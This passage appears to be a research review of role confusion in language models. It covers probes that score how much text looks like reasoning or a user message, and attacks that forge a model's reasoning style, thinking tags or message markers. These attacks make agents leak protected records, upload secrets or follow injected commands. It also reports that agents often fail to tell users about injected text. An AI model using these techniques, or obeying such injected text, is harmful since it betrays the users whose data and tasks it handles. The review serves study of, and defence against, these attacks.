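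Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by training on web text that did not come from conversations. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five versions of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. Because the versions contain the same words, the probe can distinguish them only by how the tags change the activations. The researchers excluded the activations of the tag tokens. Since an answer normally comes after reasoning, they also added random filler text so that the probe couldn't use position as a clue.

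For a token with activations h, the probe computes a score for each role r and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ), summed over all roles s.

The probe learns the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ. "CoTness" is the probability the probe assigns to the reasoning role, and "Userness" is the probability it assigns to the user role. Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness are defined the same way. The researchers usually report these values from the middle layer of the model. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

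### One conversation with three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues first applied their probes to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They tested the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and with all of its text inside a single user message. The table shows the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

| Tags | CoTness of the reasoning | Userness of the questions | Assistantness of the answers |
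|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| One user message | 85% | 82% | 92% |

With correct tags, the user's questions averaged 3% CoTness and the model's answers 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. When the tags were removed, the CoTness of the reasoning barely changed, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. Reasoning placed inside a user message still had only 2% Userness.

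Ye and colleagues conclude that thinking tags and a reasoning style shift the activations in the same direction, and that the style shifts them more. If so, a model that reads its own reasoning in a user message would process it much as if it were inside thinking tags.

### The same test on four models

The researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models to see whether the result generalized. They kept the human users' messages and had each model write its own answers. They then compared text under its correct label with the same text inside a tool message, where an agent would encounter an injection.

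| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points in a tool message, whereas it would have been close to zero if the label determined the role. The models' own answers kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98% in a tool message. The pattern was similar in early and late layers, so the models do not seem to correct the error as they process the text further.

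The tool label still had some effect, since Toolness rose on every model. This larger test also covers only user and assistant text, so the three-way comparison for reasoning comes from the gardening conversation alone. Other studies of forged reasoning have found that thinking tags can matter.

### Role confusion and attack success

When Ye and colleagues applied the probes to the 313 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%, perhaps because the forgeries exaggerated its style. After the rewriting removed this style, the forgeries fell to 29% CoTness and rose to 63% Userness, which matches their place in a user message.

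CoTness starts low in a forgery and rises as the model reads more of the text. The researchers suggest that attacks using very long prompts might work the same way, but they did not test this.

In the web-page attacks, the injected text resembled two other roles, although all of it was part of a tool result. The command to upload the secrets averaged 51% Userness and only about 33% Toolness. The forged reasoning beside it averaged 84% CoTness and only about 11% Toolness.

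#### Forged reasoning

To relate role confusion to attack success, Ye and colleagues combined the 313 original forgeries with their 313 rewritten versions and sorted all 626 attempts into groups by CoTness. The attack succeeded in 9% of attempts in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. CoTness depends only on the model's input, so the researchers could measure it before the model wrote anything.

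Part of this trend repeats the earlier result, because half of the attempts had lost their reasoning style, and those attempts had lower CoTness and succeeded less often. A more gradual test, in which the researchers removed individual features of the style, gives better evidence.

| What the rewriting removed | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| The use of "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
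| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| The clipped sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

CoTness and success fall together at almost every step. The clipped sentences matter most, but replacing just one phrase lowers success by 19 points. The exact values are less certain than their order because the table doesn't match figures elsewhere in the paper. The paper presents the table as results for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate in the main test was above 80%, and another passage gives the fully rewritten forgeries a CoTness of 29%.

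#### Injected commands

Users don't share one writing style, so the researchers needed another way to vary Userness. They kept the wording of an injected command fixed and changed only the text around it. Some of their 212 variants stated in plain words that the command came from a user or a tool, and others imitated the message headers used by other models. A control group didn't mention any role.

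The researchers hid these variants in Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 trials with an agent based on gpt-oss-20b. They measured Userness only on the command, which was always worded the same. Variants that named a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A written claim about the source of a text therefore changed how the model represented that text. The command succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest Userness group and in 70% in the highest.

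A variant that names a user might also work better for reasons unrelated to Userness. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that takes the claimed role into account. It estimates the logarithm of the odds of success:

log odds = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the text names a user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

Userness runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 adds 0.601 to the log odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise a 50% chance of success to about 65%. Userness therefore helps predict success even among variants that claim the same role.

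### Memorising attacks or recognising roles

Following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist an injection in a web page. The model could recognise that the text is tool output and treat any command in it as data, however the attacker phrases it. Or it could recognise a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of secrets. Only the first ability would protect the model against attacks unlike those in its training.

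The researchers argue that current models defend against prompt injection by recognising attacks they have memorised. In late 2025, human testers broke through the defences of leading models in nearly 100% of cases, although the same models scored near-perfectly on standard benchmarks. Memorisation would explain this gap, because benchmarks repeat known attacks while human testers keep changing theirs until one works. The probes also support the argument, because a model can't reliably use a role to reject a command if its internal representation of that role follows style.

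They also warn that memorisation has a drawback. A model that learns to give less weight to text resembling forged reasoning may also give less weight to its own reasoning, which is written in the same style. Its answers might then follow less closely from its chain of thought, and people who read that chain to check the model would learn less from it. According to Ye and colleagues, the closed models that now resist forged reasoning seem to do so in this way, producing remarks that a passage does not sound like their own thinking. This is an informal observation, since nobody outside the companies can probe these models.

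A model can resist an attack without memorising attacks or recognising roles. For example, an agent asked for a summary might decline to upload secrets because the upload has nothing to do with that task. Similarly, a model doesn't need to distinguish roles to refuse an openly harmful request from a user.

The experiments also provide more direct evidence about how models recognise roles than about whether they memorise attacks. They show that style can change how a model represents a text's role, but not why the unsuccessful attacks failed. Researchers could test memorisation by comparing attacks from a model's training data with new attacks of equal Userness.

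#### Warning the model

A model might also identify the source of a text correctly and still obey it. Ye and colleagues described a small test of this in the discussion below *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection*, the forum version of their write-up. They added a system message telling the model to watch for manipulative user messages, especially ones with forged reasoning, and repeated the attack on another set of harmful requests.

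| Model | Attack success without the warning | Attack success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to identify the forged text. The researchers interpret this as a failure to recognise where the text came from, since the models had evidently processed the warning. That is reasonable, but a model can also mention an instruction and fail to apply it for another reason.

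Ye and colleagues reported this test in reply to a reader who had pointed out that models can sometimes detect when someone has altered their earlier messages. They agreed that models may detect text that is too unusual or inconsistent, and saw this as a further sign that models rely on style. A reader then objected that the tested models were too small, because only large models seem to detect such changes.

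### Which models the probes cover

Probes need access to a model's activations, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models. The four they chose have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. There is evidence that the attack works on o4-mini and the GPT-5 models, but no measurement of role confusion in them. Both experiments that relate role confusion to the attack's success used only gpt-oss-20b.

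gpt-oss-20b may be unusually well suited to the method. The researchers write that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tested, but that a linear probe could separate reasoning less often. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good for separating reasoning. The link between CoTness and attack success might therefore be harder to measure in other models, even if the attack works for the same reason.

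Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and applied them to 2,000 injections per model. They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the probe scores separated these injections from 1,000 harmless inputs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing would give 0.5.

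| Method and model | AUC, successful injections | AUC, failed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma 4 26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Successful injections stood out more than failed ones on both models, as the theory of role confusion would predict. But Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness instead of Userness, and they call this adaptation exploratory. Successful injections stood out even more clearly with Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task. Role confusion is therefore one of several internal signals associated with success, and on these models it was not the strongest. Edelman and colleagues have used role probes to detect injections.

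### What a linear direction can miss

A linear probe measures activations along one direction for each role. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes models represent roles as directions. Even if they do, a high CoTness score for text in a user message has more than one possible explanation.

Suppose that a tag adds a vector a to a token's activations and that writing style adds another vector b. A probe with weights w then gives a score of

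w · (a + b) = w · a + w · b.

If w · b is much larger than w · a, the score will depend mostly on the style, whatever the tag is. But there may be another direction v for which v · b is zero and v · a is not. A probe along v would still recover the correct tag from the same activations.

Ye and colleagues trained their probe on neutral web text, so it never had to separate the effect of a tag from the effect of a conflicting style. Their results show that tags and style overlap along the directions they measured, but the correct label may still be present in the model.

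Some results suggest that models still respond to genuine boundaries. Toolness rose slightly when the researchers moved user text into a tool message. In the earlier experiments with forged markers, most models also obeyed reserved tokens far more often than ordinary tokens with the same text.

### Predicting an attack and causing its success

Removing the reasoning style lowered both CoTness and attack success, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the researchers changed only the text, so the new wording could have lowered CoTness and separately made the attack fail. A more direct test would edit the model's activations and leave the text unchanged.

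Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, made such edits using a related measure. They gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. The average difference between the activations in the two cases, which they call the role direction, points from text that the model should treat as data towards text that it should obey.

Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separated the two cases with an AUC of about 0.92, even when the researchers reversed the training data's link between quotation marks and role. The role direction also distinguished successful from failed attacks in 192 runs of AgentDojo, with an AUC of up to 0.835. Ye and colleagues found a similar association.

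Yu and colleagues next reduced the activations along this direction d whenever they exceeded their average μ on harmless prompts:

h ← h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) · d

Here λ sets the strength of the edit. In simple test prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, the edit lowered attack success from 46% to 26%, but the same kind of edit made almost no difference in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. A direction calculated from successful and failed attacks in Slack tasks worked better, as the table shows.

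| Model | No edit | Role direction | Direction from Slack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6% | Near 34.6% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 31.6% | 19.5% |

A direction can therefore predict which attacks succeed without letting researchers control them. This doesn't refute Ye and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Ye and colleagues compared the effects of five role labels, while Yu and colleagues compared two uses of a command within user messages and used smaller models. But the result shows why a rise in attack success with CoTness or Userness doesn't by itself prove that role confusion causes the rise.

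### Conflicts between system and user messages

If models confuse roles in general, they should also do so when nobody is attacking them. Ye and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction would win with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length. Role confusion thus seems to explain some failures of the instruction hierarchy, but an AUC of 0.74 leaves many unexplained.

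Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues studied such conflicts on a larger scale in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026). They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" and "answer in plain English", and used code to check which one a model had followed. They combined these pairs with 50 tasks and many ways of wording the conflict, and gave each of eight models 114,800 prompts.

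When given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time, so none of the instructions was too difficult. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%.

#### The effect of the system label

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers also put both instructions into one user message. They then compared how often the model followed the first instruction there with how often it followed the same instruction in a system message:

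effect of the label = success(system message) − success(first in the user message)

| Model | Effect of the system label |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 points |

Gemma 3 is a useful control because its template has no separate system role and places system instructions in the user's turn. As expected, the label had almost no effect on the model.

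These results limit the claim that models ignore labels. The instructions were the same in both arrangements, but the label changed the behaviour of six of the eight models by at least 15 points. One of the six was gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues used for most of their work. The two findings are compatible if models use labels when style is a weak cue to the role, and follow style when it contradicts the label. The instructions in this benchmark all had a similar style, whereas forged reasoning imitates the style of a particular role.

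Failure to distinguish roles is an unlikely explanation for the two Llama models' behavior, because moving an instruction between the system message and the user message made them less likely to follow it. If they could not tell the messages apart, the move should have made no difference. They may treat a separate user message as the latest request and give it more weight. If so, they detect the boundary between the messages but rank the roles in the wrong order, and better role recognition alone would not correct them.

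#### Reading and changing the outcome

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B just before it began its answer. A linear probe predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, with both outcomes weighted equally. Predictions based only on which conflict the prompt contained and how it was worded reached 80%. Similar signals appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, but the best results for those models came from tokens they had already generated, so those results are weaker evidence that the outcome was settled before the answer began.

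This probe detects the outcome of a conflict, not the role of each instruction. A model about to answer in JSON probably represents that fact somewhere, whether or not it has identified the system message correctly. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that Llama recognises roles, only that it doesn't follow the user simply for lack of an internal signal about the conflict.

The researchers tested whether this signal affects behaviour by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. They used four of the conflicts and excluded broken or repetitive replies. One direction, the average of four probes trained on the separate conflicts, raised the share of replies that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, but it had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements they tested. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised the share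 only to 15.6%.

Like the work of Yu and colleagues, this experiment shows that a direction's predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can control the model's behavior, but that researchers can sometimes find a direction that changes which role's instruction the model follows. The causal evidence comes from only one small model and four conflicts about format, tense and opening words, without any attacker or tool. A similar experiment that lowered CoTness inside gpt-oss-20b, without changing the forged reasoning in the prompt, would test Ye and colleagues' explanation more directly.

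## Whether tags or writing style make forged reasoning work

Ye and colleagues put no thinking tags around their forged reasoning. Their success shows that writing style alone can make forged reasoning work, but not whether tags would have added anything. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* by sending newer open-weight models the same forged text with and without tags.

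### A user asks for protected records

In the first study, the attacker was an ordinary user. The system message contained 150 invented customer records from a financial company, including account numbers, balances and social security numbers. It also contained rules against sharing them. The user's message consisted of a short forged thought and a request for the data. In initial tests without a forged thought, the models refused every request.

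The researchers used 100 such messages. Some claimed that the model had already verified the user, some contained reasoning towards disclosure, and others imitated notes from an earlier session. None imitated the style of a particular model. The researchers ran each message ten times with tags and ten times without on each of three models, for 6,000 runs. They counted an attack as successful if any complete value from a protected record appeared in the output, even if only in the reasoning.

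| Model | With thinking tags | Without tags | Effect of the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 3.8% | +9.6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 9.8% | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10.6% | 11.8% | −1.2 points |

Tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash. They raised it moderately on Qwen3.8-27B, and the small difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could be chance. Each rate comes from running the same 100 messages ten times, so the 3.7-point difference on Qwen3.8-27B is less certain than it would be with 1,000 different messages.

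Most of the increase on GLM-5.3-Flash came from messages that exploit the structure of a model's output. Tags raised their success rate from 1.2% to 17.5%. One type of these messages nests thinking blocks inside each other, so removing the tags also removes much of the attack.

Illendula and colleagues were surprised by this model's sensitivity because they understood that the GLM-5 generation had replaced thinking tags with separate channels. But according to a developer guide from the vendor Qubrid, which cites the vLLM project, the prompt for GLM-5.3-Flash always opens a thinking block with such a tag. If that is correct, the tag still precedes the model's own reasoning, and its sensitivity is less surprising.

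### Where the records appeared

Of the 629 runs that leaked data, 67.7% leaked it only in the answer, 20.8% only in the reasoning, and 11.4% in both. A leak in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model accepted the forged thought. Some models concluded that they were probably under attack and still copied protected data into their reasoning.

Such leaks also occur without forged reasoning, as Otroshi Shahreza found with plain requests. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), a benchmark of privacy leaks by agents that combine several tools, 11.0% of 4,000 cases leaked only in the reasoning. Illendula and colleagues' 20.8% is a share of leaks, so their comparable figure is about 2% of all runs.

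Illendula and colleagues warn that removing tags can move leaks into the reasoning instead of preventing them. Without tags, the share of leaks found only in the reasoning was 28.9% on GLM-5.3-Flash and 33.7% on Qwen3.8-27B, both higher than the overall share on either model. But this share can rise simply because fewer leaks reach the answer. The published percentages imply the following numbers of leaks per 1,000 runs.

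| Model | Reasoning only, with tags | Reasoning only, without tags | In the answer, with tags | In the answer, without tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19 | 11 | 115 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18 | 33 | 117 | 65 |

When the tags were missing, only Qwen3.8-27B leaked more often in the reasoning alone, so the warning holds for one of these two models. Leaks in the answer fell sharply on both. A company that hides the reasoning from users and keeps it out of logs and API responses would gain more from removing tags than the overall success rates suggest.

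### An agent reads a poisoned document

The second study tested indirect injection. An agent in an isolated test network had to summarise a business document that contained the attacker's text. The two unauthorised tasks were exposing secrets stored on the agent's machine and changing a software project's code, which took several steps. The researchers used MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2 because they no longer had access to the models from the first study.

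The researchers tested the attacker's text in three styles. The user-style version gave instructions for the task, presented as a security exercise. The other two were reasoning that MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-5.2 had produced for the same task, so the researchers could test each model with its own style and with the other's. The study had 1,200 runs, 50 for each combination of two tasks, two models, three styles, and tags on or off. The researchers reviewed every transcript by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the unauthorised task.

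| Model and style of the injected text | Secrets, with tags | Secrets, without tags | Code, with tags | Code, without tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, its own reasoning style | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's reasoning style | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, its own reasoning style | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's reasoning style | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Either model, user style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

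On MiniMax-M2.5, tags raised the success rate of forged reasoning in the model's own style about fivefold, from 8% to 42%. The samples were small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 3% to 19% and 29% to 56%, do not overlap. The evidence for GLM-5.2 is weaker because the rates are 16% with tags and 2% without, or eight successes and one.

Tags alone were not enough, as the user-style text never succeeded, even in the 200 runs where it had thinking tags around it. On MiniMax-M2.5, imitating the right model also helped more when the text was tagged. MiniMax's own style outperformed GLM's by 22 and 36 points with tags, but by only 2 and 8 points without them.

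The comparison between styles is less controlled than the comparison between tags, which kept the wording the same. A model's own reasoning contains its plan for the task as well as its style, and Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. MiniMax-M2.5 may have been more likely to continue its own plan. The user-style text also had different content, so its failure doesn't show that style alone made the difference.

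### Whether the agent warned the user

The researchers also recorded how often the agent's final answer failed to mention the injected text, whether or not the attack had succeeded.

| Model and style of the injected text | Secrets, with tags | Secrets, without tags | Code, with tags | Code, without tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, its own reasoning style | 71% | 65% | 68% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's reasoning style | 80% | 91% | 77% | 84% |
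| GLM-5.2, its own reasoning style | 100% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's reasoning style | 92% | 22% | 86% | 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, user style | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, user style | 18% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

The agents almost always warned the user about user-style injections but usually didn't mention forged reasoning. An agent that didn't mention it hadn't necessarily followed it. For example, when GLM-5.2 read forged reasoning in its own style without tags, in 98% of runs of the secrets task it did not mention the text, but the attack succeeded in only 2%. In most of these runs, the agent did no harm but left the user unaware that the document was hostile.

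Illendula and colleagues conclude that thinking tags make agents less likely to disclose an injection. This holds for text in MiniMax's style, most clearly on GLM-5.2, but for text in GLM's style, tags made no clear difference or slightly increased disclosure.

These figures are also less reliable than the success rates. A reviewer can check fairly objectively whether an agent exposed a secret or changed the code, but may have to use judgement to decide whether an answer mentions an injection. Some percentages, such as 71%, are impossible with exactly 50 runs, so the researchers seem to have left some runs out of this count.

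Illendula and colleagues connect the missing warnings to an earlier study, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That study inserted text into the reasoning of three models and checked, across 45,000 samples, whether they followed it and acknowledged doing so. According to Illendula and colleagues, it found that models rarely disclose such influence. Checking an agent's final answer is therefore a poor way to detect forged reasoning.

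### How the results compare with earlier findings

Ye and colleagues argue that style dominates tags, but by tags they mean the genuine labels around untrusted text. Illendula and colleagues added forged tags inside the untrusted text and left its genuine label unchanged, so their results don't show that a genuine label can override style.

Attackers can forge tags, just as they can write the kind of claims about a text's source that affected Userness in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The new results fit the general claim that models infer roles from cues that outsiders can imitate. They also support the claim that style matters, since tags around user-style text had no effect.

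These results conflict with the stronger claim that style alone is enough. Illendula and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models recognise reasoning by its style rather than its markers, but that doesn't explain why adding markers to the same text produced a fivefold increase.

The success rates without tags also conflict. Ye and colleagues' forgeries worked far more often on earlier models than Illendula and colleagues' did on newer models from the same two companies.

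| | Ye and colleagues | Illendula and colleagues, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Success without tags | 92% on GLM-4.6, 74% on MiniMax-M2 | 0% to 2% on GLM-5.2, 8% to 10% on MiniMax-M2.5, each in its own style |
| Where the forged text was | In a user message | In a document the agent read |
| What it sought | A harmful answer | A completed unauthorised task |
| Content of the forged text | An argument that an invented policy permits the request | The target model's own reasoning about the task |
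| Who judged success | A language model | A human reviewer |

The location of the text probably explains only part of this difference. Ye and colleagues' forgeries also succeeded in most trials when hidden in web pages, although those trials used OpenAI's models and counted failed uploads as successes. The content may matter more, because a claim that the task is permitted addresses the likely reason for a refusal, which a plan for carrying out the task may not do.

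On gpt-oss-20b, the earlier forgeries also scored higher on CoTness than the model's real reasoning. Text copied from real reasoning might therefore be less convincing than an exaggerated imitation, and might benefit more from tags.

Newer models may also have learned to resist untagged forgeries, as Ye and colleagues expected. Edelman and colleagues suggest that training models to resist misleading content can leave them vulnerable to fake structure, which would make forged tags more effective. But nobody has published a test of both kinds of forgery on the same model, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

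The way MiniMax's models handle earlier reasoning may explain why they respond to tags. MiniMax (2025) stresses that developers should keep the reasoning of the earlier MiniMax-M2 intact between steps, and NVIDIA (2025) describes that reasoning as enclosed in thinking tags that must remain in the conversation history. If M2.5 works the same way, it regularly processes tagged reasoning between tool results, so a tagged forgery in a document would resemble its usual input. Illendula and colleagues did not test this explanation.

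They also don't report how the tags reached the models. Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B reads each thinking tag as a single token, even with the standard splitting option on. If the newer models also received the tags as single tokens, the tags' effect could come from those tokens, the visible text or both. Testing the same tags split into ordinary tokens would separate these effects.

Some attacks on a model's reasoning need neither tags nor an imitated conclusion, because a model can adopt a false rule without treating it as its own reasoning. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack on e-mail classification that plants a false rule for labelling messages. With the thinking tags and stated conclusions removed from the planted text, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against every prompt-based defence tested.

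### Stripping tags as a defence

An application can delete thinking tags from user messages and documents before the model reads them. The condition without tags approximates this defence. Removing the tags prevented about 80% of successful attacks in MiniMax-M2.5's own style, about 70% of those on GLM-5.3-Flash, about a quarter on Qwen3.8-27B and none on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Stripping tags takes little effort and can be worthwhile, but the remaining risk is too high for an agent that reads many untrusted documents. If each attempt succeeds 8% of the time, an attacker has about a 57% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

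A filter would also have to recognise every variation that the model treats as a tag. Zhan and colleagues tested forged message markers and searched for alternative spellings that their tokenizer defence did not affect. With the best spellings, the attack's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of its rate without the defence. The test did not include thinking tags, but a filter that looks only for exact spellings could have the same weakness.

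Illendula and colleagues recommend using a classifier to screen untrusted text for the reasoning style of the model in use. They did not test one, and it could also flag harmless documents that contain deliberation. Ye and colleagues raised the concern that a model trained to distrust forged reasoning may also start to distrust its own. A classifier could avoid this problem because it would examine only incoming text.

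They also recommend monitoring the agent's tool calls instead of relying on its final answer. A network connection that opens while an agent is summarising a document is suspicious even if the agent doesn't mention it. Developers should test any of these defences on the exact model they use. Tag stripping, for example, was much more effective on GLM-5.3-Flash than on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

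## How models decide who said what

Ye and colleagues explain role confusion mainly by writing style, while Illendula and colleagues found that forged tags can also matter a great deal. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested the two kinds of cue separately. The role name after the last genuine reserved token always identifies the source of a text. By working out suitable weights, the researchers proved that a transformer, the type of network behind chat models, can find this name with just two layers. Yet they fooled every commercial model they tested, even though these models are far larger.

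Training may not single out the reliable rule, because other rules work almost as well on ordinary conversations. A model can often infer the role from a text's style and subject, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of JSON from tools. It can also infer the role from structure, by treating anything that resembles a message header as one, whether or not it contains a reserved token. These rules give different answers only when a text is misleading, and ordinary training conversations rarely contain such texts.

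### Injected requests compared with a user's requests

Edelman and colleagues first measured how well role spoofing works in the office-work part of AgentDojo. They placed a forged conversation in a tool result, using imitation markers and plausible messages. In this conversation, the assistant answered the user, who then asked for something new. They compared how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the forged user asked for it with how often it did so when the real user asked.

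| Model | The user asks | The attacker injects the request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The row for Claude Opus 5 shows why the researchers used a ratio. The attack success rate was 29.7%, but the model carried out only 28.6% of the same tasks for the real user, because it refused or failed to complete the rest. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 104% (the published 103.6% comes from unrounded rates), so the model followed the attacker about as often as it followed the user. The attack success rate alone could be misread as evidence that the model recognised and resisted about 70% of the injections.

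A ratio above 100% can occur by chance, even if a model doesn't prefer attackers. The two rates come from separate runs on a little over a hundred pairs of tasks, so the attacker's rate can turn out slightly higher. The researchers think this happened with Claude Opus 5.

In this test, the researchers gave the attacker an unusual advantage by allowing it to insert unescaped text. Software often escapes a tool's output by rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't be mistaken for part of the surrounding format. The researchers state that forged markers still reached the models as ordinary tokens, though only the provider can confirm this for hosted models.

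They then repeated the test on two models under stricter conditions. With AgentDojo's default output format, YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. These figures are a better guide to real agents than the first table, and they show that even the output format can determine whether an attack works on a particular model.

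Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5 gave a very different result. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that individual attacks from a collection of 1,130 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. The security company Gray Swan selected the attacks from a public contest, and all of them sought irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. A model can refuse such requests because they are harmful, even if it is wrong about who made them. Edelman and colleagues measured only errors about who made a request, so the two results don't contradict each other.

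### Tasks that look equally innocent

Some of AgentDojo's injected tasks are suspicious in themselves, so when a model refuses one, it is hard to tell whether the model recognised the task's source. Edelman and colleagues therefore wrote 24 tasks that could each come from either the user or the attacker. The tasks involve bank accounts, documents, calendars, e-mail and climate control.

In each task, the agent has to look something up and then take one of two actions, depending on what it finds. For example, a user might ask the agent to read the latest e-mail and add a meeting to the calendar if it includes a time and place. The attacker's text arrives with the requested information and might contain an instruction to forward a message from a certain sender instead. Every task ends in a different tool call, so the researchers could tell from the call whose request the agent had followed.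 Without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% |

Resistance in one test did not carry over to the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in this test, but on AgentDojo it followed injected requests almost as often as the user's. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio of injected to user requests followed on AgentDojo, but it failed this test every time. It may have refused AgentDojo's injected tasks because they were more harmful than most of the tasks in this test.

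These success rates are also much higher than those Zhan and colleagues found for split markers on most of their models. Edelman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the attack was constructed. Their forged messages resembled real requests, and the tasks gave the models little reason to object. Testing a model with a crude forgery may therefore underestimate its vulnerability.

### Asking a model who wrote a passage

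The attacks above combined misleading content with fake structure, so they don't show which of the two a model relies on. To separate content from structure, Edelman and colleagues designed a test called "Who Said What". They give a model a finished conversation, pick a few words that occur in it only once, and ask whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". The test doesn't require the model to use tools or decide whether to obey anyone.

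The researchers used two kinds of conversation.

| | Misleading content | Fake structure |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the messages | Real conversations between users and agents | Random text from the web |
| What misleads the model | Several messages joined into one, without markers between them | Forged markers and role names inside a message |
| Cue that is missing | Fake markers | Any link between the text and its author |

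In one condition, a tool result contains a search result, an assistant's reply and a user's question, with nothing to separate them. A model that relies on content will attribute the question to the user, although the whole message came from a tool. In the other condition, the tool result contains forged markers and the style of the text does not indicate its source, so a model that makes the same mistake must have relied on the markers.

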